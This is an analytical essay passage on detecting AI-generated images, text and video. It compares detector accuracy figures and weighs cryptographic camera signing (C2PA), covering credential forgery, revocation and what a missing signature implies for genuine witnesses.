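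Mantzarlis still considers Pangram fairly solid for measuring how much of a large collection is AI-written, but he is extremely worried about its use in individual cases. This distinction matters even when errors are rare. If a university checked 50,000 honest essays with a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.02% of them, it would accuse about ten innocent students. That would be unacceptable for those students, even though an error of that size would be tolerable in a report on overall AI use.

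Image detectors have improved a great deal, though less on unfamiliar material. The following accuracy figures come from the review by Jia and colleagues.

| Test | CNNSpot, a detector from 2020 | CoDA, a detector from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, a standard benchmark | 53.3% | 95.9% |
| Images from 13 models that the detector hadn't seen | 66.8% | 91.0% |
| Images from unfamiliar domains | 50.4% | 77.7% |

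The top row makes detection look better than it is, because a benchmark is a fixed set of images, so researchers can keep improving their detectors against it without having to keep up with new generators. The middle row is a fairer test of the durability argument, and 91% is a good result. But a detector trained mostly on portraits and landscapes might not encounter images of a flood until one happens and people want to know whether the pictures are real. Jia and colleagues argue for judging a detector by its performance in the worst conditions it is likely to face, not by its average performance.

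Capturing an image a second time, for instance by scanning a print, reduces detectors' accuracy even more. One detector in the review, DRCT, correctly classified 89.6% of images overall but only 64.3% of recaptured ones. Another, DIRE, fell from 79.4% to 1.4%, which is so far below chance that it must have been consistently wrong.

Detectors can also perform poorly in everyday use. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports figures from an image checker run by Uravation, a Japanese company. Among images whose own records disclosed the use of generative AI, the checker's appearance-based analysis rated only 39.9% as "likely" AI. This is one company's product, and better detectors exist, but ordinary people find tools like this when they search for a detector.

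The evidence for video is thinner. Jia and colleagues, who reviewed both images and video, conclude that detectors generally get worse when the generator, the subject or how the file reaches the viewer changes. A video's many frames don't solve the problem of having only one sample, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A thousand of them are worth far less than a thousand separate pictures.

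In January 2024, Srinivasan predicted in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that AI-generated text would be harder to detect than images and audio, because images and audio have more room for small imperfections that a machine can pick up. Recent results don't clearly support this, though nobody has tested text and image detectors in comparable ways. Forecasts about which signals will disappear first have not been very reliable, so people should be cautious about Mosseri's forecast too.

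### From pixels to keys and devices

A better image generator doesn't help a forger work out a camera's private key, so in that narrow sense signatures don't depend on realism. But the people who forged credentials on the Nikon and the Pixel did it without breaking the cryptography, by getting the device to sign the wrong picture. With signing, security depends less on the pixels than on the keys, the devices that hold them and the authorities that vouch for them.

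Some of the resulting failures are easier to repair than a detector's.

| What goes wrong | The repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A detector misses a new generator's images | Retrain it on that generator's output | The next generator |
| A camera model signs pictures it didn't take | Fix the software and revoke the affected certificates | Honest owners' pictures lose their standing |
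| Somebody steals one camera's key | Revoke its certificate | Fakes signed under certificates that nobody can link to it |
| An authority certifies impostors | Drop it from the trust list | Honest signers who relied on it need new certificates |
| A camera photographs an AI image on a screen | Add a check for flat or suspicious scenes | Recaptures that pass the check |

The best reason to expect signing to outlast detection is that an engineer can fix a flaw in a camera and know that the same trick won't work on an updated camera. Nobody can correct a detector's errors on a generator that doesn't exist yet.

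However, Nikon's revocation had little effect for people whose validators didn't check for it. It also took away honest photographers' credentials, whereas retraining a detector does them no harm and may even clear some pictures that the old version had wrongly flagged.

A forger can also choose the weakest target. Suppose validators trust 50 camera models, and each has a 5% chance in any year of containing a flaw that lets someone sign a fake. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model has such a flaw is

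1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

These numbers are invented, but the effect is real and grows as more manufacturers join. Readers could distrust pictures from a camera model with a known flaw if the credential identifies the model, but the designs that best protect photographers sometimes hide it.

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws would help both forgers trying to attack cameras and manufacturers trying to fix the flaws first. But manufacturers can fix only cameras that still receive updates, and people keep cameras for a long time.

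Realism matters again when a forger photographs a screen, because the deception then depends entirely on how convincing the AI image is. Sony's depth information and Apple's fraud model both defend against false input by checking the captured data, so they are effectively detectors. They have an advantage over a detector on a website because they can use distances or raw sensor readings that are lost before a picture reaches the public. Signing in the camera therefore lets detection use more data, but doesn't remove the need for it.

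### Who will have signed

Honest creators may not sign their work even when they have reason to. In Media Innovation's figures for 31,734 image checks, only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and another 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People tend to check images they already suspect, so the share of all images with C2PA data could be higher or lower. AI tools also write C2PA data, so the share of checked images with a camera's signature must be below 5.8%.

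News organisations are among the most eager adopters, but they depend on other companies' cameras and software. 小寺 describes broadcasters' goal as an unbroken chain from the camera's lens to the viewer's eye. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support only in 2025, and many newsrooms edit video in specialist programs that, unlike Adobe's Premiere, can't handle the credentials. 久遠 (2026) reports in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* that the French news agency AFP tried C2PA during the 2024 US election and expects to finish a trial system for video in early 2027. An AFP executive wants to go further than the law requires and put a watermark in all content, whether or not AI made it.

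### What a missing signature would mean

A simple illustration shows what happens as more people sign. Suppose half of all images are genuine, and nobody manages to sign a fake. Let s be the share of genuine images that carry a signature. Out of 200 images, 100 are genuine and 100 s of those are signed, which leaves 100(1 − s) genuine images without a signature alongside 100 fakes. The chance that an unsigned image is genuine is therefore

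(1 − s) / (2 − s)

| Genuine images that carry a signature | Chance that an unsigned image is genuine |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

At 5% coverage, a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature, because the chance of a fake was already 50%, but at 95% a missing signature is strong evidence of a fake. Mosseri's proposal would give viewers a reliable way to spot fakes only at the high coverage near the bottom of the table, and almost every picture in circulation today belongs near the top, where coverage is low.

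The results depend on how many images are genuine and whether forgers can sign fakes. If nine images in ten are genuine, an unsigned one still has a 31% chance of being genuine at 95% coverage. Signed fakes matter most while signing is rare. If forgers signed 1% of their fakes, and fake and genuine images were equally common, one signed image in six would be fake at 5% coverage, but about one in 96 at 95% coverage.

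A signature also helps only if it reaches the viewer. Suppose cameras sign 95% of genuine images but platforms strip the signature from 85% of copies. Viewers then see signatures on only about 14% of genuine images, and an unsigned image has a 46% chance of being genuine. Getting platforms to keep signatures would lower that chance far more than selling more cameras that sign, which would barely change it.

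The calculation works much better for a single publisher. If Suspilne signed every picture it published, an unsigned picture bearing its logo would be a forgery or a copy that had lost its credential. Readers could rule out a lost credential by going to Suspilne's own website. This may be the most durable use of signing, because it needs only one organisation to sign everything it publishes.

If most genuine images are signed, viewers have more reason to distrust the genuine ones that aren't. If there were a million genuine images and a million unsigned fakes, and 95% of the genuine images were signed, the other 50,000 would be mixed in with the million fakes. Many of them would come from witnesses who can't sign or don't dare to. If one of those witnesses posted an unsigned photograph of the flood, a viewer going by the odds would wrongly dismiss it.

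At 5% coverage, the same witness could leave the signature off and lose hardly any credibility. Wide adoption therefore forces the witness to choose between being believed and being safe, even if no law or platform requires a signature. Castellanos and Santos list "to be believed" among five things a right to reality might protect, meaning that nobody should dismiss authentic testimony as fake. The private signing methods that Paquin and others are developing would ease the witness's dilemma, but only on devices that the witness can afford and validators will accept.

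### Using several kinds of evidence

Detectors are most useful where signatures are missing, so the two methods can complement each other. Suppose a detector clears 95% of genuine images and wrongly clears 5% of fakes. At 5% coverage, an unsigned image that it clears has about a 95% chance of being genuine. At 95% coverage, the chance is only 49%. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but at 95% coverage an unsigned image is much less likely to be genuine before it is checked, so clearing the witness's photograph raises its chance only to roughly even.

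So if almost everything were signed, better detectors would be needed for the files that weren't. If people stopped developing detectors because signatures made them seem unnecessary, those who couldn't sign would have no alternative. Castellanos and Santos say that reliable detection is already inaccessible to those who need it most. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, but a service like this can examine only a small number of disputed files.

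Srinivasan compared watermarks, signed provenance, databases of AI output and detectors, and found that none did well on every technical and practical measure. For example, a database has to store what people generate, which threatens their privacy, and a watermark needs the AI company's cooperation. The comparison is almost three years old, but both weaknesses still apply because they come from how the methods work.

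Mosseri doesn't rely on signatures alone either. BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content* quotes him in the same post calling labels only part of the solution. He also wants platforms to show an account's location, creation date and other posts. This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' result, because an account's history provides more samples than a single picture. But it disadvantages a witness who opens a new account for safety and posts one photograph.

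The amount of evidence needed depends on its intended use. Jia and colleagues point out that a detector's score can justify looking at a file sooner but still be far too weak to support a public accusation. Mantzarlis similarly advises editors who suspect a reporter of using AI to try several detectors, compare the article with the reporter's earlier work, ask how they wrote it and perhaps request the document's history. An editor with an unsigned photograph of the flood could ask the photographer for the frames taken just before and after it, and check them against other people's pictures of the street.
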